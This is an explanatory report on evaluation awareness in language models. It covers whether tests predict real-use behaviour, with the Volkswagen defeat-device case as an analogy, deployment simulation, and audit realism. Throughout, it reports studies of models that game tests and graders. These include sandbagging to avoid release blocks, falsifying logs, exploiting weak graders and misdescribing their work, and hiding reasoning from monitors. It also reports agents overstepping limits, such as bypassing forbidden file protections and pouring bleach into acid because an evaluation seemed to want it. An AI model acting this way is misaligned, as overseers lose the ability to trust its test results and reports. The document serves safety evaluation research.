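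The training also seemed to help less in more ordinary conversations. OpenAI separately tests for deception, such as a model claiming to have fixed a user's code when it has not, using conversations that represent real use of ChatGPT. Deception in this test fell by roughly half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, while covert actions in the other tests fell about thirtyfold. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. It does not fully understand why the drop was smaller, but suggests models' awareness of being tested as one possible factor.

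### Reasoning about the grader

Training against scheming was not the only cause of this awareness of being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) examined an earlier stage of o3's training, which was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. The paper used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During this stage, the share of cases in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though it was not being trained on such tests.

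Their post on OpenAI's research blog argues that this is part of a broader habit called metagaming. Tabletop game players metagame when they choose a move using knowledge from outside the story. A model metagames when it reasons about rewards, grading or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. It may do so without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and it may be wrong about what the grader will reward.

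Metagaming increased even in a test where the length of o3's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In one test, the researchers told o3 that they were evaluating it. In the first version, a score above a threshold would block its release, which gave it a reason to sandbag, or deliberately do badly. In the second, a score below the threshold would block it. Over the course of training, o3 reasoned more and more about the evaluation, but only in the first version.

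More metagaming did not reliably go with better behaviour. The researchers compared o3 near the end of its ability training with the version that OpenAI released:

| Test | Cases with metagaming | Cases with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model falsifies a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Whether it underperforms when a high score would block its release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

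The log test looks like a success, but the model may just have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on how to distinguish these possibilities.

Metagaming has rarely been seen in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its programming tool, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These rates, like those in the tests, count only metagaming that shows in what the models wrote. The transcripts are also open to interpretation. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, goes through the published examples and questions whether they show metagaming.

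### One line about a benchmark

In a small experiment from November 2026, adding one line to the prompt had a large effect on a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, an artificial environment that offers a model an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post about how models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested.

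The author, peralice, calls the work "very tentative" because it took only a couple of days. Such measurements are expensive, so it covers only one environment and one added line, which peralice picked from the earlier post as the most telling. The result therefore shows that a mention of testing can change this model's behaviour a great deal, but not how often it does. After a reader's comment, peralice withdrew the original title, which called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid".

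Other observations in the post suggest why the honeypot results might mislead. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments of a benchmark that peralice was helping to build. Its average cheating rate was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But it cheated on a programming task that had unintended flaws it could exploit. It also misdescribed some of its own solutions so convincingly that peralice at first thought the graders were wrong to flag them. peralice's overall impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, comparing the two models on honeypots alone would make Fable 5.2 look far more honest than it is.

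### Models that did worse in the test

These experiments varied what a model wrote or read about tests, but always in an artificial environment. Finding the evaluation differential requires comparing the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*.

Researchers tested whether agents respect warnings that come up in the middle of long tasks, and compared the results with similar decisions in real use. The real-use decisions came from anonymised Codex records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behave best when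 they think someone is grading them. The evaluation differential for ignoring a warning was therefore positive, and the test made the models look worse than they were in use.

The models often noticed the test. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But they often misjudged the test's purpose. Some took it for a test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in a file or web page to hijack an agent. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for planted text will think it should ignore the warning. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% of those where they inferred that they should resist injected instructions. The overall success rate was 46.1%.

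A confusing scenario could also explain those figures, by causing both the wrong guess and the wrong action. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised success substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This suggests that a model's belief about what a test measures can change its behaviour, even when knowing that it is in a test does not.

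The comparison with real use is less certain than the experiment. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, so the real warnings may simply have been clearer. Six models are also a small sample. OpenAI called the result "somewhat surprising" but noted that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use. The models' ranking changed less than their scores, as in the second ImageNet test.

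### What the model thinks the test is for

Experiments on requests for dangerous information have also found that the kind of suspicion matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, 55 harmful requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, and ran each 500 times. They sorted the chains of thought that mentioned a test by what the model thought the user was testing. Some treated the request as a test of ability, such as whether the model could follow complicated instructions, and others as a test of safety, meaning whether it would refuse.

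Qwen complied with 57.3% of the harmful requests when it suspected a test of ability, and with 25.2% when it suspected a test of safety. A safety test can therefore overstate the danger from a model that mistakes it for a test of ability, and understate the danger from a model that recognises it. Qwen refused least often, 34.7% of the time, when it showed no sign of suspicion, but that difference may be due partly to the requests themselves, because some raised suspicion more often than others.

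To test for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri took chains of thought that did not mention a test and replaced one sentence in each with a suspicion they had written. Inserting the suspicion that the user was testing the model's ability to follow complex instructions, rather than its ability to refuse, changed the refusal rate by 21.9 percentage points. The general pattern also appeared in another model. The exact percentages are less reliable because the researchers chose the 55 requests that provoked the most suspicion and used a language model to classify the results.

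*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark for robots, found mixed effects. Each of its eleven tasks pairs a harmless instruction with a hazard in the scene. For example, an operator might ask the model to put away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt tested six models in settings ranging from a chat about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. In early versions, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt added one or two ordinary tasks before the hazard.

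Even so, where the reasoning was visible, it suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of cases that called for a single answer and 6% of those that involved step-by-step control. Each of the three open-weight models acted unsafely less often when it suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24% with suspicion and 39% without. But this model suspected a test more often in the settings where it acted more safely anyway, which may account for part of the difference.

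Alt found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, but one case shows that a model can act less safely when it suspects a test. The model had the task of mixing a bottle of bleach with a bottle of hydrochloric acid, which together release chlorine gas. It reasoned that this was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then decided that the evaluation "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

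Suspicion of being tested also can't explain the largest difference in *SayDo*. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm, almost entirely because of the open-weight models. In 73% of unsafe cases, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. Alt suggests that the open-weight models' safety training may cover conversations much better than control of a robot. A chat test would therefore be a poor measure of how safely these models control a robot, even if they never suspected a test.

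### Why the motive is often unclear

Some models act differently when they suspect or are told that they are being tested, which can make them look safer or more dangerous than they are. The evidence rarely shows why. A model could behave well in a test to hide its own goals, which would be scheming, but there are more innocent explanations.

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model openly objected to tests or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. It generally behaved unusually well once it had recognised a test. Anthropic did not think the model was trying to fool anyone, and suspected that recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising fake situations, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but Sonnet 4.5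 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Awareness of being tested explained part of its improvement, and the rest appeared to be real. Anthropic still considered this influence a problem, even if its cause was harmless, because it could not rule out that awareness was lowering the rates of deception it measured.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya similarly could not tell from o3's chains of thought why it misbehaved in the cases they examined, but they found no sign of the openly malicious character that some other experiments have produced in models. Even without a secret plan, a model that tries to please a grader may do harm when it misjudges what the grader wants, as in the case of the bleach, or when it believes that nobody is checking.

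Developers may not report even whether a model behaves better or worse when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks its models, in their constitution, to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. In its latest audit, evidence from inside Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better because of the test in some of these transcripts and worse in others, and readers of the system card can't tell how many there were of each.

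## Which grounds of trust hold for a system that recognises its tests?

When a model behaves differently in tests, its results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. But even when a machine cannot recognise a test, people have to judge whether the test resembles use closely enough. Decades before anyone tested a language model, sociologists were studying how engineers make that judgement.

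### Missiles and cars

In the 1980s the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied American tests of nuclear missiles, which flew from California to the Marshall Islands. In a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic instead, and nobody could check the accuracy figures against a real attack. *Put to the Test* (Marres and Stark, 2020) recounts MacKenzie's conclusion that logic and physical reality do not fully explain why people accept most test results as fact. Recognised experts also have to agree on what counts as an adequate test, and critics can always reopen the question. Trevor Pinch, another sociologist of technology, argued more generally that a test supports a claim about use only if people judge the test to be similar to actual use.

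*Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) shows how much can depend on this judgement. An American interceptor has to find an incoming warhead among decoys and collide with it. In a typical flight test, the defenders knew in advance what the target and decoys would be, and when and from where they would arrive. After two early flights to collect data, the programme cut the number and complexity of the decoys. Critics said it did so because the interceptor could not pick out the warhead among realistic ones. In 2000 the Pentagon's head of testing told Congress that the interceptor could easily distinguish the warhead from a large balloon, because the two looked so different in infrared. A hit therefore showed that the interceptor could strike a warhead in space, but gave little evidence that it could do so against an enemy who would choose better decoys.

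The interceptor could not recognise a test, so any difference between test and war came from the people who designed the test. Volkswagen sold cars that did recognise tests. Regulators measure a car's emissions on rollers while it follows a fixed pattern of speeds. One standard American pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that regulators publish the pattern so that anyone can repeat the test fairly, so manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like. Volkswagen's software used measurements such as time and distance travelled to work out whether the car was following the pattern. If the car was not, the software turned some emission controls down or off.

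In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of breaking the law. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had such software, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced more good results. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that neither the manufacturer's checks on cars already sold nor the EPA's own laboratory checks had revealed a problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by measuring emissions from cars driven on ordinary roads.

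American law uses the term "defeat device" for software that recognises a test and changes its behaviour to pass. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to an AI system that meets three conditions: some feature of the input distinguishes tests from use, the system's behaviour depends on that feature without anyone declaring it, and the change in behaviour helps the system pass. A filter that openly refuses a suspicious request does not qualify, and neither does a model that simply does worse on unfamiliar inputs. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, does qualify, because models are approved for scoring low on tests of dangerous ability.

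Volkswagen's engineers installed their device deliberately, but Ferrara's definition doesn't mention intent, so it also covers behaviour that a model picks up in training without anyone planning it. Ferrara argues that this has already happened in leading models. The definition leaves out differences that hurt the system's score. The six OpenAI models that ignored warnings more often in a test than in real use would therefore not meet the definition's third condition, even though the test gave an inaccurate picture of how they behave.

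### What an average score cannot reveal

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle shows why more testing of the same kind doesn't help. A stone is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue, so the observations cannot settle what colour the next one will be. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses the puzzle to explain how a benchmark score can fit both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at questions like these". Similarly, a model that is honest and a model that is honest only when tested give the same answers in every test. Merely asserting that test and use are similar is not evidence for choosing between such descriptions. Reynolds recommends evidence such as a sample of real cases, or tests that deliberately vary whatever might matter.

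The evaluation differential is the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use (P_T − P_D). To estimate it, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that an auditor give a model the same tasks in two kinds of context, one resembling a test and the other ordinary use. The contexts may differ in instructions, formatting or available tools, but the auditor scores both by the same rule. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model might refuse harmful requests equally often in both contexts but deceive people much more in one. The differential includes any difference in the behaviour's rate between the contexts, whether or not the model recognised the test.

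Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a single averaged score cannot reveal how much a model's behaviour differs between test-like contexts and others. Suppose an evaluation draws half its cases from each kind of context and reports how often a model follows a safety rule. A model that always follows the rule in test-like contexts and never in the others scores 50%, and so does a model that follows it half the time everywhere.

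| Model | Test-like contexts | Contexts like use | Average score | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Both models score 50% overall, and running more cases only makes that figure more precise. It can't show how much either model's results differ between the two contexts. Reporting a separate score for each context would distinguish the models, but an evaluation that contains only test-like cases can provide a score for only one of them.

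Their example of a model that schemes in 5% of tests and, with a differential of −20 points, in 25% of real cases shows what this can do to a safety claim. If the developer has stated a limit of 10% for real cases, the test seems to leave 5 points to spare, but the true rate is two and a half times the limit. In general, a claim that the rate in use is at most τ fails whenever

ED < P_T − τ

Here the margin, P_T − τ, is −5 points. A differential of −3 would have put the rate in use at 8%, and the claim would have been true. The differential therefore only has to be small compared with the margin, not zero, but a developer has to know roughly how large it is. The −20 in the example is invented, and Vishwarupe and colleagues did not measure a differential.

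They sort claims into four classes according to what a differential does to them:

- **Stable:** The claim survives. A claim that a model can do something under the conditions tested is stable. So is an upper limit on bad behaviour, if there is evidence that the test makes the behaviour more common.
- **Degraded:** The claim becomes weaker. A claim about how often a model does something in use is degraded, because the test result now only narrows the range of plausible rates.
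- **Inverted:** The test seems to support the claim, but the claim is false, as with the 10% limit.
- **Undetermined:** Nobody can estimate the differential. The auditor may lack access or money, or the task may exist only as a test, so that it has no counterpart in ordinary use.

Published results often lack a figure that this scheme needs. Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognised an evaluation in about 26% of the problems from a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. It did not report how the model's performance differed between the two, so Vishwarupe and colleagues class the claim about its programming ability in real use as undetermined. For OpenAI's training against scheming, there is evidence that awareness of the test lowered the measured rate of covert actions. But OpenAI had not published a limit in a form that could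 be compared with that rate, so Vishwarupe and colleagues could say only that the claim was at risk of inversion.

### The five grounds compared

Stable claims are usually about what a system did. Safety claims are more often about what a system will not or cannot do, and recognition of a test undermines these claims. The five grounds for trust depend on such claims to different degrees.

Readable rules depend least on tests, because a person can read a program without running it. Contag and colleagues examined 926 versions of the software for one type of engine controller and found potential defeat devices in 406 of them. Good behaviour in a test could not have hidden the software's instructions from them. But they also had technical documents from the controller's manufacturer that had reached car enthusiasts, and their search program looked for a device whose design they already knew.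 A language model has no such documents, and nobody wrote its behaviour in a test as an instruction. Inspection would be the best protection against a system that recognises its tests, but it requires that people can read the system's parts.

Test recognition can affect explanations more easily, because the model that writes the chain of thought may be reacting to the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote much less reasoning once it knew that a monitor was present. A chain of thought that reveals misconduct is still useful evidence, but one that doesn't mention a test is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports evidence for this from six open-weight models. It used a simple detector that draws on a model's internal activity to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. Given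 a random example of each, the detector picked out the benchmark question more than 70% of the time at every model's best layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model thought it was being tested. These results show that the models' internal activity contained information that could separate the two kinds of input, and that the models rarely wrote about it. They don't prove that the models had concluded they were in a test, because the detector may have picked up differences in style between benchmarks and conversations.

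Explanations from a separate tool are not necessarily safer. If a model treated LIME's altered copies of a message differently from ordinary messages, LIME's explanations would misrepresent how the model handles ordinary messages.

Trusting a system because of its benchmark scores, the third ground, means assuming that it behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. This assumption matters more when a score measures conduct than when it measures ability. A model that solves hard programming problems without cheating has the ability to solve them, even if it knew it was being tested, though it may put in less effort for a user. A model can behave honestly in a test without being honest elsewhere, so an honesty score is much weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

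With adversarial search, a failure that testers find still counts as a failure. The robot-control model that poured bleach into acid because it thought an evaluation wanted this did, after all, pour it. Testers can conclude that the model is capable of such an act, though not how often it would happen in a real laboratory. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence if the model can recognise the search. Suppose, as before, that half of all systems have a serious flaw and a search exposes it 90% of the time. After a clean search, the chance of a flaw is 9%. If flawed models recognise half of the searches and behave perfectly during those, the search exposes the flaw only 45% of the time, and the chance that a clean result hides one rises to

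0.5 × 0.55 / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5) = 35%

Certified robustness for image classifiers is an exception, because it relies on a proof and not on a search that a system could recognise.

Test recognition weakens the argument from inability most, because that argument depends on low scores, which a model can produce by holding back. Greater efforts to elicit the ability help only if the model can't resist them. A finding that a model has a dangerous ability is still valid whether or not the model recognised the test.

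| Ground | What still holds | What weakens or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | What a reader finds in the rules, however the system behaves in tests | Little, but large neural networks have no readable rules |
| Explanations | An explanation that reveals misconduct or a bad reason | The absence of anything suspicious |
| Benchmark scores | Ability shown without cheating | Rates of good conduct, and forecasts of performance in use |
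| Adversarial search | Failures that testers found | A clean search, if the system could recognise it |
| Inability to do harm | A finding that the model has a dangerous ability | A finding that it lacks one |

This result is awkward for a developer who wants to release a language model. Most of the entries in the middle column that apply to language models are reasons for caution, and the main exception is demonstrated skill at useful work. Most of the evidence that would support a claim of safety is in the right column.

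### Showing that a model cannot deceive a test

A developer could rescue much of the right-hand column by showing that a model cannot deceive its testers. But the usual way to show this is another test, and a model that could deceive its testers on the other tests might do so on this one too. If a deceptive model were certain to pass, the test would have zero severity, meaning no chance of exposing the problem. Someone who put the chance of deception at 10% before the test should still put it at 10% afterwards.

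One response is to test for the simpler abilities that deception requires. To game a test deliberately, a model has to recognise it, work out which result would help, produce that result and keep the plan out of any text that a monitor reads. A model that lacks any of these abilities cannot do this. If the simpler abilities appear first, testers can find them in models that are not yet able to hide them. This is a good argument for trusting small and old models, but it no longer works for the leading ones, because researchers have already found the simpler abilities in several of them. Ferrara cites an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 0.83 at telling evaluations from other transcripts, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4 could do badly on tests of dangerous ability when prompted to, and GPT-6 Astra can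 often control how it writes its chain of thought.

This approach also assumes that the deception is deliberate. Volkswagen's cars had no plan of their own and could not have passed a test of strategic reasoning, but they defeated the emissions test for years. A model might likewise learn in training to behave differently when the features of a test are present. Showing that it can't scheme would not rule this out.

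Another reply is to compare each new model with the one before, starting from early models such as GPT-2. Hardly anyone would suspect GPT-2 of deceiving its testers, so its low scores are believable. If a stronger model suddenly does worse than its predecessor at a dangerous task, the developer has reason to suspect it of holding back. But a small drop may be noise, as with GPT-6.2 Astra's scores in biology, and a model that holds back just enough to match its predecessor would show no drop.

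The comparison is also only as good as the assumption that each step is small. GPT-6 Astra could solve much longer mathematics problems without written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a finding that Sol needed to write out its plans would have been a poor guide to Astra. Even when every step is small, a long series of them can add up to a large difference. Reynolds states the underlying problem as a rule:

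Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are inferences, C₂ ∘ C₁ is the longer inference made by drawing C₁ and then C₂, and Warr means that the evidence supports an inference well enough for its purpose. Good evidence for each step does not guarantee good evidence for the longer inference. It may be reasonable to infer that each model in a series resembles the one before it, but unreasonable to infer that the tenth resembles the first.

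The remaining reply is to use evidence other than the model's behaviour. This worked in the Volkswagen case because the researchers could read the engine software. For language models, one option is to limit what the system can reach. A model with no connection to the internet can't attack an outside computer, however it behaved in its tests. This protection doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but somebody has to make sure that the isolation is real. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not truly isolated.

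How a system was built is another kind of evidence, but it can mislead when nobody checks it against the system's behaviour. Reynolds gives the example of companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented information) because the tools drew on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

Developers can also look for signals inside a model, but they usually have to learn what a signal means by watching what the model does. When Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal their detector used, in four of the models, the models' outputs showed more awareness of being tested, by roughly 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the signal can influence what a model writes. But without this intervention, the signal's strength on a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model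 would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model. An auditor could not use the signal alone to predict what a model would write, much less whether it would deceive anyone.

Each reply therefore reduces the problem without removing it. The replies are more persuasive together, because a model that passed the simpler tests, followed the trend of its predecessors and could not reach outside computers would have to defeat several kinds of check. Combining them helps less if the checks share a weakness, such as relying on the same tests to establish what the model can do.

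### When recognition makes little difference

There is a good case that this overstates the danger, because a system may recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Every carmaker had access to the official driving pattern, and the road study that exposed Volkswagen indicated that a BMW diesel could meet its emissions targets, according to Yacobucci. Telling OpenAI's six models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to whether they respected warnings. A line about a benchmark barely changed how often Claude Fable 5.1 cheated, but it sharply cut the rate for its successor, Fable 5.2. A reassuring result for one model may therefore not hold for the next.

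Many uses of AI also give a system little reason to behave differently during a test. A program that transcribes dictation or reads X-rays cannot recognise a test, so its buyers need to worry about the ordinary problems with benchmarks. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the worst distortion in tests of deception, because deception is the behaviour a model has the strongest incentive to suppress when it recognises an evaluation. On their account, the usual response to a differential is to narrow a claim rather than discard the test, and a developer can still make the claims that the differential does not undermine.

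Rankings can survive even when rates do not. If every model behaves 20 points better in tests than in use, the safest model in the tests is still the safest in use. More generally, for models A and B,

P_D(A) − P_D(B) = [P_T(A) − P_T(B)] − [ED(A) − ED(B)]

Two models keep the same order in real use as in tests if their differentials (the rate of misbehaviour in tests minus the rate in real use) differ by less than their test scores do. Suppose A misbehaves in 5% of tests and B in 8%. With differentials of −20 and −2 points, A would misbehave in 25% of real cases and B in only 10%, so a buyer who chose A for its test score would get the worse model. In OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, the ranking mostly held, but the differentials varied by as much as 27 points between models, enough to reverse the order of models with similar scores.

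How justified the worry is for a particular model depends on the size of its differential, which developers seldom publish. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model talked about being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. The evaluator couldn't tell from this talk whether the results were wrong, so the claim is what Vishwarupe and colleagues would call undetermined.

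## Can tests be built that still predict behaviour in use?

Developers can measure a model's evaluation differential, and they can also try to keep it small by building tests that closely resemble use. To find out whether a test succeeds, its makers have to forecast how often a model will misbehave, release the model, and compare the forecast with what happens. Very few tests have been checked this way.

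### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI described one that has in June 2026. In deployment simulation, a new model answers messages that people really sent to an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give these steps:

1. Collect recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Pick a user's message at random in each one, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
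3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model as a grader to count each kind of failure in the new replies.
5. After release, make the same count on the new model's real conversations.

The rates from step 4 are the forecast, and step 5 checks it. The main trial covered 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4. OpenAI registered its forecasts before the release in March 2026. It revised them afterwards, when it had improved the simulation, but nobody on the team had yet looked at the real rates. Four of the 20 show how mixed the results were:

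| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 releases. An error of that size means forecasting 15 or about 7 cases in 100,000 when the true rate is 10. The simulation anticipated that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that false statements of fact would fall by half, but they rose. Calculator hacking, in which a model does sums in its web browser but acts as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as forecast.

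Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first was OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The second method, which assumed that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model, was much harder to beat. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 failures but was no better on the overall measure that OpenAI had registered. Where the rate changed substantially, it came closer in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need to get those cases right, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

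To find the source of the errors, the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where the forecast should have matched the real rates apart from chance. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live service, and less from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since dealt with the likely main cause. Even with better engineering, the comparison can't reveal failures the grader misses, because the same grader counts failures before and after release. The forecast and the real rate could then agree and both be wrong.

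The replayed conversations were also hard to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as evaluations.

### Agents with simulated tools

An agent's session is harder to replay because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. It may open files, run programs and send requests to network services, and by the time of the test those files and services have changed. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

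OpenAI responded by having a second language model simulate the agent's tools. When the agent issues a command, the simulator writes the result the real tool would probably have returned. OpenAI gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to some network services. Williams and colleagues then showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

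Even so, the simulator has to keep an invented world consistent. If an agent lists a folder's contents and later opens a file in it, the two answers must agree, and so must every later answer that depends on them. The record of the original session helps less when the new model takes a different route. In December 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that inconsistencies in simulated results can still reveal that an environment is artificial and can influence the model's behaviour.

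The evidence that this version predicts behaviour in use is weaker than the evidence for chat. When the researchers replayed about 120,000 of their colleagues' coding sessions, GPT-5.4's simulated failure rates roughly matched its real ones. This shows that the simulation can reproduce the behaviour of a model already in use. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5, but no later rates to compare them with.

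### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Replaying ordinary conversations mostly produces ordinary situations, so to see what a model does when it can get at a colleague's password, for example, testers usually have to set the situation up. Many use Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates the tools while the model under test responds.

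In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) score such tests by their realism win rate. A judge model compares a test transcript with a real one and picks out the test. The win rate is the share of pairs the judge gets wrong. Standard Petri audits of cheating on programming tasks scored 4.6%. When the auditor could use real instructions, tool descriptions and code, the audits scored 32.8%.

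Borrowed material helped much less when the situation was odd. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero until the researchers rewrote the story, which raised it to 15%. Adding the real material then raised it to only 19.3%. The judge also found real conversations suspicious if they contained harmful requests. A test of rare and dangerous situations may therefore never look fully normal, because those situations don't look normal in real life.

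Another approach is to have the model under test help make the test more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafted several versions of each move, a copy of the tested model criticised them, and another copy picked the one most like real use. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. In the more realistic audits, Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more, often by going along with harm buried in routine work. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, because much of its earlier misconduct had consisted of drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, and the new audits lacked the crude provocations that had triggered them. Nobody compared either set of results with real use, so it is unknown which is closer to how these models behave with customers. The method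 also gives the tested model some influence over its test. The researchers saw no sign that any model exploited this, but did not study it.

The most convincing test scenarios start from a real session. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took public records of people working with coding agents, cut each one at a natural pause, and had an auditor continue it towards a situation chosen to tempt the agent. A judge rated these continuations about as realistic as the original sessions, with win rates of 0.42 and 0.43, while scenarios built from scratch scored 0.29. In 900 audits, no model stated outright that it was being tested, but five wondered about it, and one of them remarked that an invented file code looked like a "fake mocked value".

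Lim and Neo's results agree with real use on one point. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, had reported that the model sometimes does more than users ask. In the audits, Kimi K3 kept bypassing file protections after a written instruction forbade it, while the other two models stopped. This shows a shared tendency, but the audits can't show how often it occurs in real use. They measure how often a model misuses a colleague's password once it has found one, and predicting misuse at work would also require knowing how often models find passwords there. Anthropic urges similar caution about frequencies from its own audits, because the search deliberately looks for interesting failures.

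### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Realistic tests try to keep a model from suspecting that it is being graded. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead studied how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes graders want. When graders reward honesty, a model that pursues only a high score behaves the same as an honest one. Telling both models in the prompt that the grader prefers something else doesn't reliably distinguish them, because capable models may think the statement is a trap.

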